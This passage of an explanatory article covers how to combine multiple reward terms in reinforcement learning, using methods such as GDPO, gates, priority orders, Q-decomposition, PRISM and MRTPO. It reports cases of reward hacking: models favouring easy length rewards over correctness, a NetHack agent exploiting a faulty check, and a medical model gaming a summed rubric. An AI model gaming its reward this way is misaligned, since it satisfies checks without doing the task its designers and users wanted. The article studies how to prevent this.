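| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1, 1 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
| equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

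GDPO multiplies each term's result by its weight, then adds the weighted results. Finally, it rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions so that adding more terms doesn't make the training updates larger. Without this rescaling, some runs failed to learn.

Liu and colleagues say that GDPO can also separate attempts with equal totals. In their example, three attempts each total 1, but the first two satisfy only one term and the third satisfies only the other. With equal weights, however, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Whenever two terms add up to the same total for every attempt, a gain on one means an equal loss on the other, so their separate advantages cancel.

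GDPO usually did somewhat better than GRPO in the experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Over five runs, GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format, while GDPO averaged 32.8% and 80.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gaps were smaller, 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. A more detailed signal is not enough by itself, though. Removing only the division by the standard deviation also separates more cases, as the table shows, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model then never learned the format.

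Separate normalisation also risks magnifying small differences. If four attempts differ by 0.001 on one term and by 1 on another, dividing by each term's standard deviation makes the two differences count equally before the weights apply. To keep the first term negligible, a designer would have to give it a very small weight.

Verma had less success with the method and titled a chapter "GDPO: The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on two or three rewards, most of which were 0 or 1, while Verma's search agent had five terms, several of them graded. GDPO may work well in one setting and not the other, so designers should compare it with ordinary GRPO on their own reward before adopting it.

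### When a smaller weight changes little

Changing how the algorithm normalises the reward terms did not stop the easier term from dominating. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model, on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Writing less is easier than solving harder problems. When they trained a smaller version of the model, it reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

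They then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Cutting the length weight to 0.5 barely changed how often the larger model exceeded the limit. They concluded that a model often maximises a much easier reward regardless of its weight.

GRPO's formula explains part of this. Suppose all four attempts at a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. With a weight of w on length, the total rewards are w, w, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so the advantages are 0.87 for the short attempts and −0.87 for the long ones, whether w is 1 or 0.01. Even a small weight on length therefore has its full effect on the problems where the model most needs to think for longer. This cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because halving the weight also made little difference under GDPO, where the weight doesn't cancel in the same way.

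### Paying for the easy term only after the hard one

Liu and colleagues' alternative is a gate, which earlier work had also used. If rₖ is the easier term and rₗ the harder one, the gated term is:

- rₖ, if rₗ is at least some threshold t
- 0, otherwise

For the mathematics problems, this means that a short response earns the length point only if the answer is correct:

| Response | Plain sum | Gated sum |
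|---|---|---|
| correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row changes, but a model can reach that row without solving anything. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, a quick guess narrowly outscored careful work. With the gate, the guess would earn 0.10 for correctness and 0.10 for brevity, or 0.20 in total. Careful work would still earn about 1.00, if its length doesn't depend on whether it is correct.

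The results for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, allow a comparison between gates and weights. The figures are percentages of responses from the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4 | 85.6 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| No gate | 1.0 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| No gate | 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
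| No gate | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| No gate | 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| Gate | 1.0 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| Gate | 0.75 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| Gate | 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| Gate | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

Every model trained without a gate was less accurate than the original, although far fewer of its responses were too long. Models trained with GDPO and a gate were more accurate than the original at all four weights. They averaged between 70.4% and 71.2% on five mathematics tests, compared with 68.6% to 69.3% for GDPO without the gate.

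The case against weights is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. Under GRPO, lowering the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25 raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.2% to 53.3%. A gate with a weight of 1.0 also reached 53.3%, but it left 29.2% of responses too long, compared with 4.9% for the smaller weight. For a designer who used GRPO and cared about length, the smaller weight was the better choice. Liu and colleagues tried no weight below 0.25 and report no repeated training runs for this experiment. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of three points is about one problem.

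Gating the length reward made its weight easier to use. Under GRPO, each reduction in the weight led the model to write long responses more often, as a designer would expect. Under GDPO, most of the change came when the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.75.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model to write programs, first with a gated length term and then with a third, ungated term that rewarded code for running without errors. On one set of problems, adding the third term under GDPO cut the share of faulty programs from 13.2% to 2.5% and left the pass rate almost unchanged. On another set, it cut the share from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. The third term may not have needed a gate because running without errors is a step towards working correctly.

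### A gate that opens gradually

Verma's gate, a response to the five-term reward whose total rose while accuracy fell, opens by degrees. Here A is the weighted total of the four terms other than F1:

reward = F1 + g(F1) × A, where g(F1) = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

| F1 | g(F1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 |

A completely wrong answer earns nothing for citing its sources or searching efficiently, but a partly correct one earns a little, so the agent has a reason to search well before it can answer perfectly. This gradual gate suits a graded score such as F1, but it has no effect on mathematics answers that are simply right or wrong, because there are no partial scores to reward. Verma also argues that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but this matters less because GRPO uses only the reward's value, not its derivative.

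Three of the four terms inside A are penalties, and the gate removes them when the answer is wrong. The agent is then no longer pushed to search less on questions it gets wrong, but it is also no longer penalized for sending malformed requests on those questions. A perfect answer receives 1 + 0.731A, which is negative if A is below about −1.37. The agent would then get a higher reward by answering wrongly. A designer who gates penalties should therefore limit how large they can get.

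The agent performed best with this gate, and an agent trained on the plain sum did worse. Verma also tried a fixed gate that did not respond to correctness, and judged it the worst of four variations on the setup. If the fixed value replaces g(F1), that version is also a weighted sum, so the result suggests that the link to correctness matters more than the size of the weights.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained language models to answer multiple-choice medical questions and subtracted two ungated penalties from the reward for correctness. One applies when the model's reasoning closely resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", which suggests that the model has announced an answer without working it out. The other applies when the model writes too much before the section set aside for reasoning. Bin Tarek and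 Beheshti report less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with their baselines. Because the penalties apply to right and wrong answers alike, the model can't avoid them by answering wrongly. But the designer has to know each trick in advance, while a gate on correctness withholds reward from any trick that leaves the answer wrong, including unknown ones.

Their correctness reward also shows how easy it is to leave a combination unspecified. The formula gives +1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format, but defines no value for a correct answer in the wrong format.

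Verma warns that if nearly every attempt scores 0, the gate stays closed and the agent learns nothing from the gated terms. The remedies are to train on examples first, give partial credit or start with easier tasks. In the extreme case of the NetHack agent, the message reward taught it to survive long before it completed the task. If a gate had withheld this reward until the agent found the oracle, the agent would have had nothing to learn from. A gate also wouldn't have prevented the agent's hallucination trick, because the game's faulty check would have opened the gate.

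### The courier robot with a gate

For the courier robot, the obvious gate gives T only if the robot passes nobody. P still applies as before. In the third building, the direct route scores −3, because the robot loses the 5 points for delivery and still incurs the penalty for one close pass. The detour scores −2 and staying put scores 0, so the robot stays put. It also stays put in the second building, so the gate has replaced a safety fault with a failure to deliver.

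That may be an improvement, since people would probably prefer a missing parcel to a robot brushing past them, but it isn't what the designer wanted. The gate stops the robot from earning points on the direct route, but it doesn't make the detour worthwhile, because a 12-minute delivery still scores less than no delivery.

The gate does make that second problem easier to fix. Without the gate, raising T to 20 minus the minutes sent the robot down the direct route in the second building. With the gate, the direct route earns nothing for the delivery, and the detour scores 8. The robot takes the detour in all three buildings, and would in any other building where the detour takes less than 20 minutes.

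Another way to avoid both faults is a strict order of priorities. The robot first rules out every option except those that pass the fewest people. Among these it keeps those that deliver the parcel, and only then compares times. The detour wins in every building:

| Combination rule | Training | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| T + P | Detour | Stay | Direct |
| T counts only if the robot passes nobody | Detour | Stay | Stay |
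| The same gate, with T = 20 − minutes | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Pass nobody, then get the highest T | Detour | Stay | Stay |
| Pass nobody, then deliver, then be quick | Detour | Detour | Detour |

The fourth row shows that the order alone isn't enough. T mixes delivery with speed, so a slow delivery still ranks below no delivery. The last rule works because it treats delivery and speed as separate goals and puts delivery first.

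### What strict priority costs

A strict order has no exchange rate between goals, whereas the weighted sum had one that was wrong in the third building. Under a strict order, no gain on a lower goal can make up for even the slightest loss on a higher one. The robot would take a three-hour detour to avoid one close pass, and it would never deliver in a building where every route passes somebody.

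Chance makes this worse. Suppose somebody steps out of a doorway on one detour in a thousand, and the robot passes them closely. A robot that strictly minimises its average number of close passes would never leave its dock, because staying there guarantees zero. In the table, the detour ranked first under the strict order only because the robot passed exactly zero people on it.

Measured quantities cause a similar difficulty, because a lower-priority goal matters only when the options tie on every higher one. Two walks by a four-legged robot will almost never use exactly the same torque, so if a designer put *CARO*'s fourteen terms in strict order with torque at the top, the other thirteen would hardly ever affect the outcome. The designer could treat small differences as ties, but would then need a threshold for each term. The designer would also have to choose from about 87 billion possible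 orders of the fourteen terms.

GRPO needs a number for each attempt, so the designer also has to turn the order into a score. Widely spaced weights can do this if the quantities have limits. For the courier robot, +100 for a delivery, −1 per minute and −1,000 per person passed gives the same choices as the strict order, as long as every trip takes less than 100 minutes. However, the large penalty can drown out differences in speed during learning. Suppose that three of four attempts deliver in 8, 10 and 12 minutes without passing anyone, and the fourth delivers in 5 minutes but passes one person. The fourth gets an advantage of −1.50, and the others all get about 0.50, with a difference of only 0.008 between the fastest and slowest of those three. The robot learns almost nothing about speed until most groups contain no close passes.

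### Constraints in place of penalties

A constraint sets a limit on one quantity and lets the agent maximise another within it. For the courier robot, it could be:

maximise the average of T, while keeping the average number of people passed closely at or below d

The designer chooses the limit d instead of a penalty. A common training method keeps a penalty in the reward but adjusts it automatically, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is well within the limit. Liu and colleagues mention a related method for language models, Safe RLHF, which adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training.

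People who work in the building may find a limit such as "at most one close pass in a hundred trips" easier to judge than a penalty such as "−3 per person". The right penalty also depends on the building. To keep the robot off the direct route, the penalty per person has to exceed 1.5 in the training building, 2.5 in the second and 5 in the third, so the designer's fixed penalty of 3 was too low for the third.

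The automatic penalty may also be too low for a building the robot hasn't trained in. If the robot trains only in the first building, the penalty may stop rising soon after 1.5, because the robot is already within the limit. In the second building, a robot that maximised this reward would then take the direct route, which scores 5 − 3 = 2. The designer's fixed penalty would at least have kept it from passing anybody there. Meeting the constraint in training therefore gives no margin for a new environment unless the designer adds one, for example by training the robot in more varied buildings.

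A limit on an average also allows individual violations. With d set to one close pass in ten trips, the robot in the third building would do best by taking the direct route on one trip in ten and staying put on the rest, which averages 0.5 points per trip. Even a limit of zero wouldn't fix T, which would still give a 12-minute delivery a lower score than no delivery, so the robot would stay put in the second and third buildings.

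### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to respect traffic law, ethics and local custom, and all the rules these involve are hard to rank from first to last. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and a "rulebook" orders the rules by priority. The order can be partial, meaning some pairs of rules have no ranking between them.

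The courier robot's rulebook might put "pass nobody closely" at the top and "deliver the parcel" below it, with "be quick" and "save the battery" at the bottom, unranked against each other. A route that passes nobody closely then ranks above one that does, whatever the time or battery use. If two safe deliveries differ only in that one is faster and the other uses less power, neither ranks above the other.

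The designer can therefore settle the important priorities without ranking every minor pair of rules. But the robot still has to choose a route, so someone could rank the last two rules or combine only those two in a weighted sum. Badly chosen weights would then waste a few minutes or some battery charge, but could never send the robot past a person to save time.

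## Deciding whether to split the reward and how to keep its parts apart

Weights, gates and priorities settle conflicts between terms that already share a reward. Software engineers also try to prevent conflicts through isolation, which means limiting what each feature can affect.

### Plugins, apps and controlled channels

Kästner and colleagues give the example of two plugins for WordPress, a program for running blogs. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it changes the last two characters of the weather tag, so the weather plugin no longer recognises it.

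WordPress reduces such clashes by offering separate extension points, such as the text of a post or the links in the header. Plugins that change different parts of the page don't interfere, although WordPress doesn't strictly enforce the separation. Separate extension points don't help the weather and smiley plugins, because both need the text of the post. Android isolates apps more thoroughly by running most of them in "sandboxes", where they can't reach each other's internal state, files or screen output.

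Engineers rarely want complete isolation, because features often have to work together. Android therefore lets apps exchange certain messages, called intents, through channels that the operating system controls. The operating system can change or block a message, for example when an app tries to make a phone call without permission. If several apps can play a video, Android asks the user to choose one.

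Reward terms are usually kept separate in the code, but they conflict later, when training uses all of them to change one policy. To isolate them properly, a designer would have to separate what the policy learns from each term. The alternative is not to split the reward.

Kästner and colleagues point out that splitting a system is optional in machine learning, because the mental limits that force people to divide ordinary software don't apply to learning algorithms. In the caption competition, some teams combined several models and others trained just one. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo used 18 models, while other researchers trained a single model to turn sensor readings directly into steering angles. Kästner and colleagues see building in knowledge of the problem and reusing models as the main reasons to split. Their argument is about models, but a reward designer can similarly choose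 between adding up terms and asking for one overall judgement.

### One judgement or several terms

When no program can check an answer, developers often have a language model judge it against a checklist called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a program computes a weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives one score, so nobody has to tune numerical weights.

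*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides evidence for the overall judgement. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions with a weighted sum of separate criteria. Its score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in text.

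Because the reward was a sum, an answer could make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. The researchers showed this before training by editing the model's answers. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

When the judge scored the same list as a whole, the model recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. It recovered a third when the criteria were scored separately but a group of criteria earned credit only if the answer met all of them. Grouping helps by rewarding improvement on hard criteria more than on easy ones. Suppose a model meets two easy criteria 95% of the time each and a hard one 20% of the time. Under an equally weighted sum, a small improvement on any of the three adds the same reward. If all three form one group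 and are independent, an improvement on the hard criterion raises the reward whenever the answer meets both easy ones, which happens 90% of the time. An improvement on an easy one raises it only 19% of the time, because the answer must also meet the hard one.

None of these changes brought the model back to its original 54.1. The harm also depended on the subject. In medicine, two judge models without a rubric both preferred the untrained model, but in creative writing they almost always preferred the trained one. In science, one judge chose the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. No clinicians judged the medical answers, so these results depend on the judge models.

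Separate terms are easier to diagnose. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a single verdict can't show which criterion was responsible for it. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) adds that separate checks average out a judge's independent errors. With nine equally weighted criteria, averaging reduces independent errors of equal size to a third. But if the judge favours long answers on every criterion, averaging doesn't reduce that error.

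*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes criteria-based rewards as less prone to over-optimisation than models that score overall preference. The medical experiment doesn't contradict this, because its overall judge still used the checklist. A designer can get the advantages of both by training on the overall score and recording the separate scores. If the overall score rises while the score for referrals falls, the designer knows to check the referrals.

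### A separate value estimate for each term

A designer who keeps several terms can give each its own learner. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a design of this kind, Q-decomposition, which Russell and Zimdars introduced in 2003. A Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes a particular action now. Each learner estimates Q-values for its own term, and an arbiter adds them up and takes the action with the highest total:

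Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here, s is the current situation and a is an action. The arbiter needs the numbers, not just each learner's favourite action. In the courier robot's training building, T's favourite is the direct route, while P rates the detour and staying put equally. The totals of −1, 2 and 0 show that the detour is the best compromise.

Splitting can also make learning easier. Simpkins and Isbell describe a simulated rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can be arranged in 25³ = 15,625 ways. If one learner tracks only the rabbit and the food, and another tracks only the rabbit and the wolf, each has to handle only 25² = 625 arrangements.

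However, the sum can be badly wrong if each learner estimates its values as if it would choose all the later actions. This example adds numbers to a case from *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017). The courier robot stands between parcel A, worth 10, and parcel B, worth 8. The trip ends when the robot picks up either one. Rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay.

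| Action | Learner A's estimate | Learner B's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take parcel A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take parcel B | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait one step | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 |

Learner A values waiting at 9 because the robot could take parcel A at the next step, and learner B values it at 7.2 because the robot could take parcel B. The robot can't do both, but the arbiter adds the two estimates, so the robot waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it keeps waiting forever. With rewards r₁ and r₂ and a discount factor γ (0.9 here), this happens whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than either reward alone.

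To fix this, each learner can update its estimates using the action that the arbiter actually takes next. The Sarsa algorithm does this, whereas standard Q-learning updates each learner's estimates as if that learner's own best action will be taken next. With the fix, each update multiplies both estimates for waiting by 0.9 as long as the robot keeps waiting. After five updates their total is about 9.6, which is less than 10, so the robot takes parcel A. Learner B's estimate for waiting then falls to zero, and the total for waiting settles at 9.

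Laroche and colleagues proved that if every learner observes the full situation, the repaired updates add up exactly to ordinary Q-learning on the combined reward. If the learners observe only parts of it, their estimates may never settle, because each one's estimates depend on what the others are still learning. In a simplified Ms. Pac-Man game, the faulty version scored about as well as the repaired one until the researchers added noise, which made the faulty version very unstable.

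The proof also shows a limit of Q-decomposition. Once the estimates are right, the robot makes the same choices as one trained on T + P, so it still stays put in the second building. But the designer can see from the separate estimates that the robot rejects the detour there because T is −2 for a 12-minute delivery, not because of the penalty for passing people.

### Arbiters and Arrow's theorem

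Adding Q-values makes sense only if a point of reward is worth the same in every learning module. Someone who writes all the reward terms can put them on the same scale, but programmers who combine modules from different authors may not be able to. If the wolf module's rewards are ten times as large as the food module's, the rabbit will hardly ever look for food.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that no ideal arbiter can solve this problem, as Simpkins and Isbell recount. They treated the modules as voters and the agent's action as the result of an election. The economist Kenneth Arrow had studied which procedures can turn individual preferences into a collective ranking, the question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas wanted an arbiter with five properties:

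- It works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers the same action, the agent takes that action.
- Whether another action is available doesn't affect preferences between two actions.
- Multiplying one module's values by a constant doesn't change the outcome.
- No module always gets its way.

If there are three or more actions, no arbiter has all five. The fourth property rules out a plain sum, since the arbiter can't treat a large number as a strong preference. Voting on rankings avoids that problem but has others. Suppose the courier robot has modules for speed, safety and battery use:

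| Module | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Direct | Detour | Stay |
| Safety | Detour | Stay | Direct |
| Battery | Stay | Direct | Detour |

Two of the three modules rank the direct route above the detour, two rank the detour above staying, and two rank staying above the direct route. Whichever option the robot takes, a majority of the modules rank another one higher.

The theorem no longer applies if the designer gives up one of the properties. Designers usually give up the fourth, using weights to put all the terms on a common scale. Another option is to multiply the modules' values instead of adding them. Making one module's values ten times larger then makes every product ten times larger, so the ranking stays the same. But this works only if all the values are positive, and most penalties are negative.

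Simpkins and Isbell give up the last property. Their arbiter, Arbi-Q, has its own reward and learns which module to follow in each situation. For the rabbit, this reward is 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When they multiplied the wolf module's reward by 10, an agent that summed Q-values did worse, but Arbi-Q didn't.

This comparison favours Arbi-Q, because the researchers scored both agents on the quantity its arbiter learned to maximise. Somebody still has to write the exchange rate between food and safety into the arbiter's reward. The arbiter can choose only among each module's top-ranked action, so it may miss a compromise that no module ranks first.

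### PRISM: one policy for each reward

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. To write a response, it adds up the policies' scores for each possible next token and subtracts the negative policy's score:

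z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ − λz₋

Each z is a score for the token, z₋ comes from the negative policy, and the weights α add up to 1 + λ. The policies share one model, because separate models would take too much memory, and each has a short learned prefix that selects it. Training the positive policies updates both the shared model and their own prefixes, but training the negative policy updates only its prefix, so that the shared model doesn't learn to fail.

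Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GRPO on the sum of the rewards, GRPO on their product, and GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. They trained models on multiple-choice science questions with rewards for correctness and format. On GPQA, a harder test, the percentages of responses with the right format, the right answer and both were:

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
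|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 / 29.7 / 0 | 37.3 / 27.2 / 10.5 | 48.0 / 33.9 / 16.5 |
| GRPO, sum | 17.0 / 29.5 / 6.3 | 77.5 / 27.9 / 21.2 | 88.0 / 29.9 / 27.5 |
| GRPO, product | 27.7 / 30.8 / 9.6 | 38.0 / 27.9 / 11.2 | 84.8 / 28.8 / 24.1 |
| GDPO | 26.3 / 28.4 / 8.7 | 76.6 / 29.0 / 21.4 | 85.9 / 29.9 / 26.8 |
| PRISM | 81.3 / 33.0 / 28.4 | 88.0 / 29.2 / 25.7 | 88.2 / 31.9 / 28.6 |

PRISM produced the most responses with both the right format and the right answer, but mainly because it taught the format better. No method's accuracy was much above the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, and every method reduced the largest model's accuracy.

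The main result for Qwen2.5-1.5B also seems to contain an arithmetic error. Liang and colleagues report an overall score of 71.3, against 63.3 for the best alternative. The three PRISM figures in the table average 47.6, but their calculation uses 58.5. With the correct average, the overall score is about 65.9, and PRISM's lead falls from 8.0 points to 2.6.

On a test of calling software tools, PRISM reached 53.5% accuracy and GDPO 52.1%, but GDPO was 0.2 points ahead on a second measure of accuracy. When the researchers added rewards for format and length, GDPO's accuracy fell, while PRISM's hardly changed. With PRISM, a user can also change the weights α without retraining.

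In theory, mixing policies is similar to mixing rewards. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the fact that if each policy is the best one for its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, then a weighted product of the policies is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Mixing PRISM's positive policies therefore has much the same target as ordinary training, although it may get closer to it. The negative policy changes the target, because it penalises a response that fails badly on one reward even if it does well on the others.

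Hamidieh and colleagues also note that combining policies one token at a time generally gives a different result from combining them over whole responses. Suppose two policies each start half their responses with "Yes" and half with "No". After "Yes" they prefer different next words, and each gives its own choice a probability of 99% and the other's choice 1%. After "No" they agree. With equal weights, the product over whole responses starts with "No" about 83% of the time, because the policies agree only after that opening. The token-by-token mixture still starts with "No" half the time, because each policy, like the learners that kept the robot waiting, scores the first word as if it would write the rest alone.

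PRISM reduces this problem by training the policies on responses generated by the mixture. When Liang and colleagues instead trained each policy on its own responses, accuracy on the tool test fell from 53.5% to 52.5%. The drop is in the expected direction but small, and the published table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

### MRTPO: crediting each reward to its own tokens

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, keep a single policy and separate the rewards within each response. GRPO and GDPO give every token in a response the same credit. If a model writes a database query that runs but selects the wrong column, the reward for running also reinforces the wrong column. Their method, MRTPO, works as follows:

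1. The model writes a response, and each reward's checker scores it.
2. The model reads its response again after a prompt that includes the information all the checkers used, such as the required format, an error message or a reference answer.
3. It reads the response once more without one checker's information.
4. The training program measures how much the model's prediction changes at each token. Tokens where it changes a lot receive more of that reward's credit.

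For a token with relevance q, where the average in the response is q̄, the credit is multiplied by

w = (1 − β) + β × q/q̄

With β = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, a token with twice the average relevance gets 1.5 times the usual credit and an irrelevant one gets half. The weights average 1, so each reward keeps its total influence on the response.

Averaged over repeated training runs, the results were:

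| Task | Model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, six tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Database queries, six tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Following instructions, average | Qwen3-4B | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Following instructions, average | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Tool calls, live test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.8 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
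| Tool calls, live test | Qwen2.5-3B | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.6 |

MRTPO's gains are modest, and on one of the instruction tests Qwen2.5-7B scored lower with it than with GDPO, 53.5 against 55.3. The difference in learning speed was larger. After ten training steps on tool calls, the smaller model produced the right format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO and in 2% with GDPO, though each step took 10% to 20% longer with MRTPO.

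Two more experiments support this explanation. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on database queries fell from 73.2 to 71.0, slightly below GDPO. When they used one shared set of weights for all the rewards, the model scored 72.6. So most of the gain came from putting credit on relevant tokens, and a smaller part from doing so separately for each reward.

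The method needs a checker with information that can be written as text and that changes the model's predictions. A reward for short responses has no such information, so Zhai and colleagues leave its credit spread evenly. This is unfortunate because models tend to learn easy rewards like length at the expense of correctness.

### One robot in one building

The courier robot can take only one route at a time, so even perfect separation of the reward terms can't let it take both the direct route for T and the detour for P. To change which route it takes, the designer has to change the terms or the combination rule.

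Separation also doesn't stop an agent from using a skill learned from one term to exploit a flaw in another. If the NetHack agent had one policy for the game's messages and another for finding the oracle, the first could keep the agent alive long enough for it to discover the hallucination trick while following the second. More precise credit might help it learn the trick sooner. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient training also makes misspecified rewards easier to optimise.

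Household devices have the same problem even when their software is completely separate. Kästner and colleagues mention a smart switch that controls a space heater's power supply. The switch can save electricity as its designer intended and still leave the room cold, even though the two devices never exchange messages.

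## Deciding which combinations to train and compare

Suppose a designer has written ten reward terms and wants to know which of them cause trouble together. The direct way to find out is to train with every combination of terms switched on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Training is partly random, so each combination needs several runs with different random seeds. With five seeds, that makes 5,120 runs. The ten terms form only 45 pairs, but training on each pair alone would still take 225 runs, and many of those would combine two penalties that teach a robot to keep still.

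### Filtering out unlikely pairs

Telephone engineers also had too many combinations to analyse in detail. Calder and colleagues found wide support for filtering, a quick first check that removes unlikely combinations so engineers can spend their time on the rest.

Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes (2005), in *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS*, describe each feature with four short lists:

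- preconditions, such as "Bob's line is busy"
- triggering events, such as "Alice calls Bob"
- results, such as "the network redirects Alice to Carol"
- constraints, such as "Alice, Bob and Carol are different people"

A program then looks for two features that can be active at once and have the same trigger but different results. For example, if Alice is on Bob's screening list and calls while he is on the phone, call forwarding on busy redirects her call and incoming call screening refuses it. The program also looks for chains, in which the result of one feature triggers another. A chain is suspicious if the two results contradict each other or if the features keep triggering each other forever, as two phones forwarded to each other can. There are six rules, so twelve feature descriptions need 6 × 12² = 864 checks, which run quickly because the lists are short.

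A suspicious pair may be harmless, because the detailed design may already resolve the conflict. To check, the program generates two test scenarios for each conflict over results, one for each feature's result. If both can happen, the design is ambiguous. If only one can, the design already gives one feature priority, and the engineer has to judge whether it is the right one. The filter can also miss interactions, since it relies on simplified descriptions and a list of contradictions that somebody has to maintain.

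Filtering can help even without written specifications. In *Exploring feature interactions without specifications* (2018), Rocha, Meinicke and colleagues tested a tool that draws a graph of how features affect one another while a program runs. In a controlled study with 24 people, those using the graphs identified suspicious interactions more than three times faster than those using the best existing tool.

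A reward designer can write similar lists, noting when each term applies, what behaviour raises it and what assumption it rests on. In Verma's reward for the search agent, every search triggers the cost penalty, which rests on the assumption that a few searches are enough. Cost and answer accuracy may therefore conflict on hard questions. Other interactions are harder to spot. An agent can avoid the penalty for malformed requests by making fewer requests, which could lower its accuracy. A designer could miss this because the penalty seems unrelated to the other four terms, and drop its four pairs to shorten the list from ten to six. Because the designer has to consider every way of satisfying a term, including unintended ones, a filter is safer for deciding which pairs to test first than for ruling pairs out.

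### What the detection contests found

Researchers held two contests to compare automatic tools for finding interactions. According to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), entrants in the 1998 contest had five months to analyse ten telephone features, then about two weeks to analyse two more together with the original ten. Six teams or individuals entered.

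The winning tool, Lutess, relied on testing. In *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, du Bousquet (1999) describes how her team modelled a small network with four users. Lutess generated random but physically possible sequences of actions, such as lifting a receiver or dialling a number, and a second program checked the network's responses against the features' properties. The team tested 78 configurations of one or two features this way, with about a million test cases for each.

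Lutess found 83 interactions, 14 of which weren't on the organisers' list of valid interactions. It missed 19 that were on it, so it found a little over three-quarters of the list.

Most of the errors came from the properties. The Teen Line feature blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. Du Bousquet's team took this to mean that the subscriber shouldn't be charged for any call during those hours. Forwarded calls cost money, so Lutess reported a conflict between Teen Line and call forwarding, which the organisers didn't accept. The team missed other interactions because nobody had written a property about when a call ends, which the feature descriptions left implicit. Hanging up usually ends a call, but with call waiting it can happen partway through one.

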